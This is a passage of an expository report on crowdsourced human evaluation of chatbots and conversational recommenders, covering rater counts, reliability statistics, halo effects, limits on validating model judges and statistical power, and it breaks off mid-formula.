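# Crowdsourced human evaluation of dialogue systems: evaluator numbers, rater background and reporting standards

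## How a crowdsourced evaluation of a chatbot works

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person in speech or text. Some systems book tickets or answer questions, some only chat, and conversational recommenders suggest items such as films or products. Their quality is hard to measure because people do not always agree on what makes a dialogue good. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that what counts as good often depends on what the system is for. Comparing a reply with a stored model answer does not help much, since many different replies can suit the same moment in a conversation. Researchers therefore ask people to judge the conversations. In a crowdsourced evaluation, they recruit these people through an online platform, pay them a small sum, and average their judgments into a score for each system.

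### One study from start to finish

A recent evaluation of film and product recommenders shows the steps. In *FACE*, Joko and Hasibi (2025) needed human scores to test their automatic method for scoring conversations. They took their dialogues from *CRS Arena* (2024), a platform that had collected 474 conversations between real users and nine conversational recommenders. They dropped seven unsuitable ones, such as those in which the user spoke only once, leaving 467 dialogues with 2,235 system replies.

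Joko and Hasibi then recruited raters, the people who judge the conversations (often called annotators or evaluators). They used Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for online research, and admitted only workers from English-speaking countries who had at least 1,000 earlier submissions and a perfect approval record. Each worker first had to pass a quiz on what the questions meant.

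The raters then read dialogues in batches of 20, which took about 40 minutes and paid £6. They scored every system reply for relevance and interestingness, then answered five questions about the dialogue as a whole, including whether the assistant understood the request (0 to 2) and what their overall impression was (0 to 4). Joko and Hasibi hid some items that experts had already answered among the rest, and excluded raters who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time. Three raters judged each item, and in the 8% of cases where they tied, more raters joined until the tie broke. Averaging each system's results gave a ranking of the nine systems.

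The protocol is all the choices about how to collect the ratings: the instructions, questions, interface, order, pay, screening and exclusions. The rater background is where the raters came from, what languages they speak, and what they know about chatbots or films.

First-party raters judge a conversation they took part in, as the users of CRS Arena did when they talked to the recommenders and then gave feedback. Third-party raters, such as the Prolific workers, judge the transcript of someone else's conversation. They have to guess what the user wanted from the exchange, which a first-party rater already knows. But only one person held each conversation, so a researcher who wants several opinions on the same dialogue needs third-party raters.

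Judgments also vary in form. A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two systems' responses or dialogues. CRS Arena used pairwise comparisons to produce a preliminary ranking of its nine systems with the Elo method, which is also used in chess. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) describes a third-party version in which Prolific workers read two dialogues and picked the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or answered that the two were about the same.

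### Raters, dialogues and ratings

Three numbers describe the size of such a study, and authors often don't distinguish between them: the number of raters, the number of dialogues they judged, and the number of ratings. A rating is one rater's answer to one question about one dialogue or one reply, so the number of ratings grows with the number of raters, dialogues and questions.

Joko and Hasibi clearly report the numbers of raters (109), dialogues (467) and ratings (20,962). Raters answered two questions about each of 2,235 replies and five about each of the 467 dialogues. That makes 6,805 things to judge, and each received slightly more than three ratings on average. The average rater supplied about 190 ratings.

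A second study reports its counts in a way that could mislead readers. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had Prolific workers read 200 film-recommendation dialogues and respond to 18 statements about each on a scale from 1 to 5. A person played the recommender in these dialogues, so the study examines the raters and not any chatbot. In their abstract they report 1,053 annotations from 124 workers, but they removed seven of those workers for failing quality checks. The remaining 117 judged nine target dialogues each, which gives exactly 1,053. Each annotation is a whole questionnaire, so by the definition above the study has 117 raters, 200 dialogues and 18,954 ratings. This doesn't affect its findings, but a reader who compared its 1,053 with Joko and Hasibi's 20,962 would conclude that their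 study was twenty times as large, when the two are nearly equal in ratings and in raters.

### From the laboratory to the crowd

Before crowdsourcing, researchers brought people into a laboratory to test dialogue systems. *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, describes trials at Cambridge University in which students and staff came in for an hour. They held at least 20 spoken dialogues based on set scenarios, such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant in the city centre, and filled in a questionnaire after each dialogue. A supervisor sat with them and advised them on how to rate consistently.

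Yang, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing*, objected that laboratory evaluation was slow and costly, and that the few people a laboratory can afford may not represent the public that will use the system. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They posted transcripts of 11,000 calls to a Pittsburgh bus-information line at five cents each, and about 700 workers rated them in 45 days for a total of $350. Three members of the team then checked the work and accepted 8,394 of the submissions.

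Crowdworkers can also act as first-party raters, who judge their own conversations with a system, rather than third-party raters, who judge other people's. In 2011, Jurčíček and colleagues had workers telephone one of three variants of a restaurant-information system and then report whether they had found everything they were looking for. The trial drew 140 callers, compared with 17 in the Cambridge laboratory. Each call cost $0.20 instead of $0.80, and the researchers no longer had to spend several weeks recruiting.

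The two trials ranked the systems consistently by a success rate that an algorithm computed from the calls. Deriu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a large enough crowd matches the laboratory, but it supports a narrower claim, because the callers' own reports gave a different ranking. The variant with the highest computed success had the lowest reported success in both trials, at 56% on Mechanical Turk and 60% in Cambridge. The two groups of callers put the other two variants in opposite orders, though the margins of error were too wide to draw much from that difference. When Jurčíček and colleagues inspected 30 of the rated dialogues, they also found many failures that callers had marked as successes. The trial gave good evidence that crowd workers produce usable conversations, but weaker evidence that their ratings can replace those of supervised users.

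Crowdsourcing became common in dialogue research anyway because it was cheap. The original platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, has since closed permanently; its *Closure FAQs* (2026) give the date as September 30, 2026. Older studies that used it can no longer be repeated with the same pool of workers.

### Why people still do the rating

A cheaper alternative to crowd raters is a model judge, a language model that receives the transcript and a question from the researcher and returns a score. In 2022, Mehri, Choi and colleagues defended human evaluation in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* on the ground that people understand a conversation far better than any automatic measure does. That defence is weaker now because language models have improved so much.

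A stronger reason to use human raters is that a model judge's score only predicts what people would say. If a paper claims that people find one chatbot better, that prediction has to be checked against human ratings. Joko and Hasibi collected their ratings to make this check, and they point out that model judges tend to favour longer responses and text from models similar to themselves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a statistical procedure for deciding when a model may replace human raters. They found that a model sometimes can, but the procedure needs a modest set of items that humans have rated.

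That check is only as good as the human ratings it uses. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two raters judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues. They matched the model judges in 59% of ratings and each other in only 47%. This seems to show both that the model judges did well and that two raters per pair are an imprecise standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives a starker example from text summaries. The same model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowd workers who had rated the same summaries. Reporting only that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore leaves out who those humans were. For recommenders, Müller and colleagues conclude that a model judge should be treated as one more rater, whose scores need the same pooling and checking as anyone else's.

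Crowd workers may now be handing their tasks to a chatbot. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on a research platform, across 712,930 submissions to studies of all kinds. About 1% showed AI assistance, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. This is reassuring, though people willing to donate their histories may not be typical. Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded answers, which would include scores on a scale, but the platform's detector covers only open-ended text.

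### Chatbots A and B

This report uses an invented study as its running example. A research group has built a film recommender, B, and wants to show that it improves on an older one, A. The group collects 100 dialogues with each system. Three raters each read all 200 transcripts and give each transcript a single score from 1 to 5 for overall quality. B's average is 0.3 higher than A's, and the group writes in its paper that B is better.

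Each average comes from 300 ratings, so B's scores total 90 points more than A's. The gap would be the same if raters had given B one extra point in 90 of its 300 ratings and scored the two systems the same in the rest.

Published studies typically use three raters, and the rest of the example is realistic too. For *HGCRS* (2026), a paper on a new film recommender, three raters scored replies from eight systems at 100 points sampled from each of two dialogue collections. They used a scale from 0 to 2 for fluency, for informativeness, and for whether the system was right to recommend something at that moment or just to chat. The new system came first on every question, by between 0.07 and 0.14. On a 1-to-5 scale, which is twice as wide, those leads would be 0.14 to 0.28, a little smaller than B's. The raters saw the replies in shuffled order and without the systems' names, but the paper does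 not say who the raters were. *Multi-Type Context-Aware Conversational Recommender Systems via Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes much the same evaluation, also with three raters and a scale from 0 to 2. In both papers the raters judged single replies, whereas the raters of A and B judge whole dialogues.

| Study | Raters | Items judged | Ratings | Ratings per item on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
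| Joko and Hasibi | 109 | 467 dialogues and the 2,235 replies in them | 20,962 | about 3 |
| Müller and colleagues | 117 | 200 dialogues | 18,954 | about 5 |
| *HGCRS*, each collection | 3 | 800 replies | 7,200 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 200 dialogues | 600 | 3 |

### The argument behind "B is better"

By themselves, the 600 ratings show only that three people gave 100 transcripts of B higher scores, on average, than 100 transcripts of A. The paper's claim also covers other people and future conversations. The group needs five premises to infer that claim from the ratings.

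1. The averages reflect the dialogues more than the raters' habits. Some raters are strict, some never use the ends of the scale, and some just like chatty assistants. The usual evidence on this point is agreement, meaning how far raters give the same dialogue the same score. The property that the premise needs is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the dialogues and not from raters or noise.

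2. The difference is larger than a fresh draw of raters and dialogues would produce by chance. Three other raters reading 200 other conversations with the same two systems would give a different gap, perhaps 0.5, perhaps slightly below zero. The related notion for someone planning a study is statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists.

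3. The raters can stand for the people the claim is about. If "better" means better for people looking for a film to watch, then three members of the group's own laboratory are a doubtful substitute, however carefully they read.

4. The result does not hang on an unstated detail of the protocol. Perhaps the raters read all of A's dialogues first and B's afterwards, or perhaps the instructions told them to reward detail. A different and equally sensible choice might have closed the gap, and a reader who does not know which choice the group made cannot judge.

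5. Another team could repeat the study and find the same. A repeat of this kind, which checks whether the results come out close to the original, is a reproduction. It takes money as well as a full description. *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026) covers only the accuracy of film recommendations, because human evaluation of the replies is harder and more costly to reproduce.

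The third and fourth premises both concern validity, whether the scores measure the quality they are said to measure. Raters can be perfectly consistent and still give invalid scores, for instance if all three score fluency when asked about usefulness.

Anyone who has the 600 individual scores can check the first two premises, but a table of averages is not enough. The next two depend on facts about the raters and the procedure that only the group knows unless it has published them. Checking the last premise requires running the study again.

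## Agreement between raters and the reliability of average scores

Close agreement between raters is weak proof that their scores are sound, because raters can agree closely and still fail to tell a good dialogue from a bad one. If the three people who rated A and B had agreed on the score for almost every transcript, the research group would probably still present this as proof.

### Matching scores and useful scores

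*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, the plan for a review of measurement in health research, notes that authors often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, although agreement concerns whether scores are identical and reliability concerns how well scores distinguish between the things being rated.

Agreement between raters is different from the reliability of their average scores. Suppose two raters each score the same ten dialogues and give nine 4s and one 5, but they give the 5 to different dialogues. Their scores match on eight of the ten dialogues but don't show which dialogue is best. If a strict rater instead gives four dialogues 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient rater gives the same dialogues 2, 3, 4 and 5, they never agree on a score but rank the dialogues identically.

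Ratings can also be right on average even when individual ratings are unreliable. If a dialogue deserves a 3 and five people give it 1, 5, 2, 4 and 3, a single score can be off by as much as two points, but the mean is correct. This is why researchers pay several people to rate the same dialogue.

Averaging ratings does not make them more valid, as Narayanan's analysis of text summaries written by 16 systems shows. The five crowd workers were consistent. One worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the reliability of the five-person average was about 0.83. But the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the three experts. The crowd's scores varied more with the news article being summarised. Narayanan claims only that the two panels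 measured different things, not that the experts were right. Still, a researcher could not have used the crowd's ratings to rank the 16 systems.

### Krippendorff's alpha

In the ten-dialogue example, the raters matched 80% of the time mainly because both gave almost nothing but 4s. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing two quantities. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same dialogue. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set, whichever dialogues they belong to. Then:

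alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The two raters differ by one point on two of the ten dialogues, so observed disagreement is 0.200. Their 20 scores form 190 pairs, 36 of which combine a 4 and a 5, so expected disagreement is 36/190, or 0.189. Alpha is therefore −0.06, which means the raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

Alpha is 0.71 for the strict and the lenient rater, even though they put the dialogues in the same order. An ordinal version of alpha, common for Likert ratings, replaces the squared difference with a distance based on how many ratings lie between the two scores, and gives 0.73 here. Both versions count a difference in severity as disagreement.

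Alpha is also imprecise when there are few items. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, reanalysed a textbook example in which four people sorted 12 items into categories. Alpha was 0.74, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 1.00, and dropping the one item on which all four disagreed raised alpha to 0.86. Hughes also found that a different method, which two other software packages use, gives intervals that are far too narrow. Its "95%" intervals contained the true value about 74% of the time.

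### Splitting the variation into its sources

The intraclass correlation expresses reliability directly. In the simplest version, the one-way model, each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the dialogue, and a residual that holds everything else. With V for variance:

one-way intraclass correlation = V(dialogue) ÷ [V(dialogue) + V(residual)]

Hughes shows that the squared-difference version of alpha estimates this ratio, so the two figures should be close on the same data.

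The crossed model adds an effect of the rater, so that severity has its own term:

reliability of one rating = V(dialogue) ÷ [V(dialogue) + V(rater) + V(residual)]

Suppose 30% of the variation in the scores for A and B comes from the dialogues, 20% from the raters' severity and 50% from the residual. The reliability of one rating is then 0.30. Leaving the rater term out of the denominator raises it to 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call the version with the rater term "absolute agreement" and the version without it "consistency", and recommend reporting both when raters differ in severity.

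Whether consistency or absolute agreement matters more depends on which raters scored which dialogues. In the comparison of A and B, every rater reads all 200 transcripts, so a strict rater lowers both systems' averages equally. The gap between them stays the same, and consistency is enough. On a crowdsourcing platform, different people usually rate different dialogues. A dialogue may then score badly only because its raters were strict, so the rater term has to stay in the reliability calculation.

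*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* calls reliability a characteristic of the population because it depends on how much the rated items differ, not only on the raters. If raters and noise contribute a variance of 1 and the dialogues contribute 0.25, reliability is 0.20. Adding some broken dialogues that raise the dialogue variance to 1 increases reliability to 0.50, even if the raters are no more careful.

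*Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026) reports good reliability for the overall score when nine experts rated 60 answers from a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot and printed health material. A coefficient that pools all 60 answers includes the differences between the three sources, so it doesn't measure how well the experts could distinguish between two answers from the same chatbot.

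### How reliable crowd ratings of recommenders are

The most direct evidence on conversational recommenders comes from Müller and colleagues, who had 117 raters assess 200 dialogues using 18 statements. The dialogues came from ReDial, a collection of over 10,000 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The statements came from CRS-Que, a questionnaire that covers dimensions such as accuracy, novelty, trust and rapport. CRS-Que is designed for people who have used a conversational recommender, but these raters were third parties, and Müller and colleagues asked them to answer from the point of view of the person looking for a film.

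The raters were native English speakers and received £3.75 for a task that took about 23 minutes. To catch people who were not reading, the researchers added a dialogue they knew to be poor to each batch. Two other items told raters which answer to select. Each of the 200 dialogues received four to eight ratings, with an average of 5.27. The researchers chose 200 dialogues and five raters for each to have an 80% chance of detecting an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06.

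| Dimension | Reliability of one rating (crossed model) | Reliability of the average of about five | Ordinal alpha | One-way intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
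| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Even on the two most reliable dimensions, accuracy and satisfaction, 70% of the variation in single ratings came from the raters and noise. Averaging about five ratings raised reliability from 0.30 to 0.69 for these two, and from 0.12 to 0.41 for humanness. Müller and colleagues follow a convention in which values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and above 0.75 good. By that standard, the averages were moderate for 15 dimensions, poor for three and good for none.

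The study of ReDial conversations concludes that outside observers can judge practical qualities fairly consistently but struggle with social ones. They can tell from a transcript whether the recommendations fitted the request more easily than whether the two parties got on. That may be right, but both parties in every conversation were people, so the recommenders may hardly have differed in how human they seemed, and reliability is low when the rated things are alike. Had the study mixed a stilted older chatbot with a fluent new one, the same raters might have judged humanness much more reliably. Reliability for accuracy and satisfaction could also rise or fall with real systems.

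Müller and colleagues also did not compare their raters' answers with those of the original film seekers. The 0.69 for satisfaction therefore means only that another group of about five similar raters would probably give similar averages, not that the film seekers were satisfied.

### Seventeen zeros

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the others. The one-way intraclass correlation is 0.00 for 17 of the 18 dimensions, while alpha reaches 0.28 on the same ratings. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in how strictly raters score. They say these differences far outweigh the differences between dialogues in the one-way model, whereas alpha depends only on the relative order of the dialogues and the crossed model removes personal bias.

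I don't think this explanation works. Alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement, as the strict and lenient raters showed. The crossed-model formula that Müller and colleagues use doesn't remove severity either, because it keeps rater variance in the denominator.

Nor could severity alone have produced the zeros. Liljequist and colleagues worked out roughly what the one-way formula gives when the same k raters score everything and differ in severity:

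[V(dialogue) − V(rater)/k] ÷ [V(total) − V(rater)/k]

If the total variance for satisfaction is 1, V(dialogue) is 0.30 and, in the worst case, severity accounts for all of the remaining 0.70, then the one-way figure with five raters is 0.16/0.86, or 0.19. The distortion should be smaller still in this study because different workers rated different dialogues. Severity then acts like ordinary noise, and the one-way figure should be close to 0.30.

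Transparency is the only dimension where alpha, the crossed model and the one-way model agree, all giving 0.22. The other 17 zeros look more like a fault in fitting the one-way model than a true result about the raters. The team has published its data and code, so someone could check this. Until then, the crossed-model figures are the ones to rely on, and alpha is within 0.03 of them on every dimension.

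### The halo effect

CRS-Que treats its 18 dimensions as separate qualities, but raters mostly did not distinguish between them. Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings for each dialogue and checked which dimensions rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed the tightest group. A second group contained user control, adaptability and attentiveness, and a third contained accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency. The three groups were also closely related to each other. Only humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability were separate from them.

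Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a dialogue influences their answers about its particular qualities. Some of the overlap may have other causes, since accurate recommendations tend to satisfy people. Also, only about five people rated each dialogue, so one that happened to draw lenient raters would score high on many statements at once. Humanness and rapport may be less distinct than they appear, because noisy scores tend to correlate weakly with everything.

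Another study of recommenders found less of a halo. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models*, had ten people score 80 dialogues between simulated users and real recommender systems on 12 factors. The human scores were fairly independent across factors, while the scores from model judges were correlated, moderately for some models and much more strongly for others. So a halo is not inevitable with human raters, though the two studies differ in too many ways to tell what reduced it.

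If the raters of A and B had answered 18 questions and B had come out ahead on 15, those 15 results could be closer to one finding than to 15 separate ones. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about only a few core dimensions, such as satisfaction and usefulness.

### How many ratings to average

Averaging helps because every rating of a dialogue contains the same dialogue effect, while the raters' quirks partly cancel out. With k raters, the rater and residual variances shrink to 1/k of their size. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

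reliability of the average of k ratings = k r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) r]

For satisfaction, with r = 0.30 and five raters, the reliability of the average is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. Reaching 0.75, the bottom of the "good" range, takes 7 raters per dialogue for satisfaction and 22 for humanness, where r = 0.12. If the overall scores for A and B are as reliable as satisfaction, the three-rater average for each transcript has a reliability of 0.56. This makes the score of any one dialogue unreliable, but the systems can still be compared because averaging over 100 dialogues for each system also reduces noise.

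Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a task outside dialogue. For each of 353 word pairs, they collected 13 ratings of how similar the two words were in meaning, then repeated the collection. Alpha between the two collections was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings of each pair, the formula predicted well how alpha rose as more ratings were averaged.

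Wong and Paritosh also point out that researchers commonly average their ratings but report the reliability of a single rating, which understates the quality of the data. Müller's satisfaction ratings could correctly be reported as "alpha = 0.28" for a single rating or "reliability = 0.69" for the average. Wong and Paritosh recommend giving both, because the first figure describes the rating process and the second describes the scores that people go on to use.

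The formula assumes that raters work independently, but the experts in Narayanan's data rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Some of that increase may come from errors they corrected, and some from conformity, which would raise agreement without adding information about the summaries.

### The ceiling on model judges

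Researchers usually validate a model judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Noise in the human scores limits how well any judge can do on this test. Imagine a perfect judge, whose score for each dialogue is the average that an unlimited supply of raters would give. The average from a few real raters equals this ideal score plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to the ideal score, the covariance between the two is just the variance of the ideal score, and the correlation works out as:

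√[V(ideal score) ÷ V(observed average)] = √reliability

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this ceiling and shows how to estimate it when items have unequal numbers of ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) arrives at the same ceiling. A perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with a single satisfaction rating per dialogue, and about 0.35 with a single humanness rating.

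| Raters per dialogue | Satisfaction: reliability | Satisfaction: ceiling for a judge | Humanness: reliability | Humanness: ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Cumlin tested the idea by splitting existing sets of ratings in half and predicting, from one half alone, how well the two halves would correlate. For 1,349 films in MovieLens, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73. For one large set of speech clips, they were 0.26 and 0.30, respectively. None of the data came from dialogues, but the algebra doesn't depend on what people are rating.

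A fixed pass mark for judges makes little sense because agreement between human raters varies from task to task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) excludes any judge whose correlation with the human consensus is below 0.80. That threshold was reasonable for its own data, where raters agreed closely on the accuracy of answers. With humanness ratings like Müller's, even a perfect judge would reach 0.80 only if the consensus averaged the scores of about 13 raters.

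*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sets too low a ceiling on how well a model judge can agree with human raters. Three people scored participants' work on three tasks, and the judge's correlation with their average score was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The paper treats the average correlation between two raters as the practical ceiling, reasoning that a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. However, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.30, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.55 with either of them and 0.75 with the average of three raters. A judge that only matches the correlation between raters may therefore have a lot of room to improve.

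A single overall correlation can also hide where a judge fails. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a task in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and the model. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the human figure was 1.00 and the model's was 0.83. On the 16% with the most disagreement, the human figure was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37. Part of this pattern arises because selecting unanimous items forces the human figure to 1.00, but the model still got some clear cases wrong, and including the ambiguous items in the overall figure concealed those errors. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in people's preferences between chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations.

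The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues compares the model directly with human raters instead of using a pass mark, but it requires the same people to rate every item, which crowdsourced studies rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The procedure draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, computes alpha, replaces one of the three ratings with the model's, and computes alpha again. After 300 repetitions, the model passes if the researchers can be confident that alpha has not dropped by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. With a human alpha of 0.28, that allows a drop of about 0.07.

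The study tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Results on conversations varied. In DICES-350, where people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, alpha among human raters was 0.20, and substituting a model lowered it for 10 of the 11 models. In ConvAbuse, which concerns abuse aimed at chatbots, human alpha was 0.72 and the best models raised it very slightly. About 100 items were often enough for a clear result.

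Passing the test means little when the human ratings contain hardly any signal. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Four of Müller's 18 dimensions have alphas below 0.2: explainability, interaction adequacy, rapport and humanness. A team that wanted to automate ratings on these dimensions would first need better human ratings.

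Reliable human scores don't guarantee a meaningful validation. Noise in the scores from Narayanan's crowd panel limited the correlation a judge could reach with them to about 0.91, so it cannot explain why the judge's correlation was only 0.04. A judge model 64 times as large as the smallest one tested correlated far better with the experts' scores, but no better with the crowd's.

### When raters disagree because they want different things

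All of these calculations treat disagreement as error, but raters may differ in what they want from a film recommender, such as questions about mood or three titles straight away. A reliability of 0.30 could therefore come from careful raters with different preferences.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that how ratings should be used depends on whether a correct answer exists. If none exists, they advise scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority. Suppose that on every item, 60% of people prefer system B's reply and 40% prefer system A's. A model judge that always picks B agrees with the majority 100% of the time, but with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. They recommend the same approach when a correct answer exists but mistakes on obvious cases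 do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones.

How to interpret disagreement between dialogue raters depends largely on the wording of the question. If they are asked "Was this user satisfied?", the user knows the answer, so third-party raters who disagree cannot all be right. Each rater has their own true answer to "Would you like to use this assistant?" Müller's instruction to adopt the film seeker's perspective falls somewhere between these two kinds of question.

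When each rater scores a dialogue only once, the data can't show whether an unusual score reflects the rater's taste or carelessness. As Liljequist and colleagues explain, a rater's particular reaction to one dialogue and random error merge into a single residual term. Separating them would require the same person to rate the same dialogue again some time later. If the rater gave the same unusual score again, that would point to taste.

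Averaging scores is legitimate even if much of the disagreement between raters is a matter of taste. The mean still estimates how much people like these raters enjoy the dialogue, and the Spearman-Brown formula still indicates how stable that mean would be with a new set of similar raters. But the mean doesn't show the spread. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same average as 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3, and a designer would want to know which occurred, so researchers should publish the individual ratings or at least their distribution.

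A model judge can also hide the spread by making a panel look more unanimous than the public is. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. They also suggest running the test separately within each group of raters whose views matter. This requires at least three ratings of every item from each group, and the team behind A and B has only three ratings of each transcript in total.

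## The number of raters and the power to detect a difference

Even if the scores for the 200 transcripts were perfectly reliable, B's lead of 0.3 could still be due to chance in which raters and conversations were sampled. A significance test gives the probability of a lead at least this large, by either system, if the two systems were equal. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when that probability is below 5%.

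Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is the size they assume. They have to assume a size because they don't know the true difference in advance. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study has 80% power to detect.

Studies with low power often miss real improvements. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two less obvious problems. A small study's significant results tend to exaggerate the difference (a Type M, or magnitude, error), and some favour the wrong system (a Type S, or sign, error).

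### One preference per person

Power is simplest to calculate when each person compares the two systems once and picks one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A study of 25 people has about 30% power to detect this preference, and one of 100 people has over 80%.

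With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72%, choose B. The true figure is 65%, so the study reaches significance only when B is more popular in the sample than in the population. Samples that reach significance show an average of 76% for B, which puts B's margin over an even split at 26 points instead of the true 15. With 100 people, 61 votes are enough, and the average significant result is between 66% and 67%.

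The number of people needed rises steeply as the preference gets weaker:

| Share of people who prefer B | People needed for 80% power | People needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |

Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges that rank medical answers, gives about 114 observations for a 65% win rate at 90% power, almost the same as the figure in the table. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number needed for 90% power is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin. For a 60% preference, the margin is 0.10 and the rule gives 263 judgments.

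Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two language models' replies. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median pair needed only 26 votes, but the closest tenth needed about 395 or more. Lee also reports that 17.6% of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less and says these need at least 500 votes. That seems too high for some of them, since Lee's formula gives 263 votes at a margin of 0.10 and reaches 500 only at about 0.07. But Lee leaves out ties, so all these figures are a best case.

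Lee suggests estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. If 56% of 50 pilot votes favour B, the formula gives 731 votes for the main study. But the margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70% the main study would need only 66 votes, and at 42% A would be the better system. Gelman and Carlin warn against basing sample sizes on early data for this reason, and because researchers tend to follow up the pilots that look promising.

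Lee's argument about null results is stronger. If a study has too few votes to detect a small margin, finding no significant difference does not show that the two systems are equally good.

### Why 300 ratings from three people are not 300 independent ratings

All of these numbers were calculated as if every vote came from a different person. If three people cast 100 votes each, the votes from any one person reflect that person's tastes and partly repeat one another.

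The design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. Here each of the three raters is a cluster of 100 votes. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 300 votes carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. At that ρ, no number of additional votes from the same three raters would bring the total above the equivalent of 60 independent votes (3 ÷ 0.05).

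The raters of A and B gave scores instead of votes. For scores, the error in the difference between the two systems' averages has three parts:

variance of the difference = t²/R + 2d²/N + 2e²/(NK)

R is the number of raters, N the number of dialogues per system and K the number of ratings per dialogue. The other three letters are standard deviations, or typical distances from the average:

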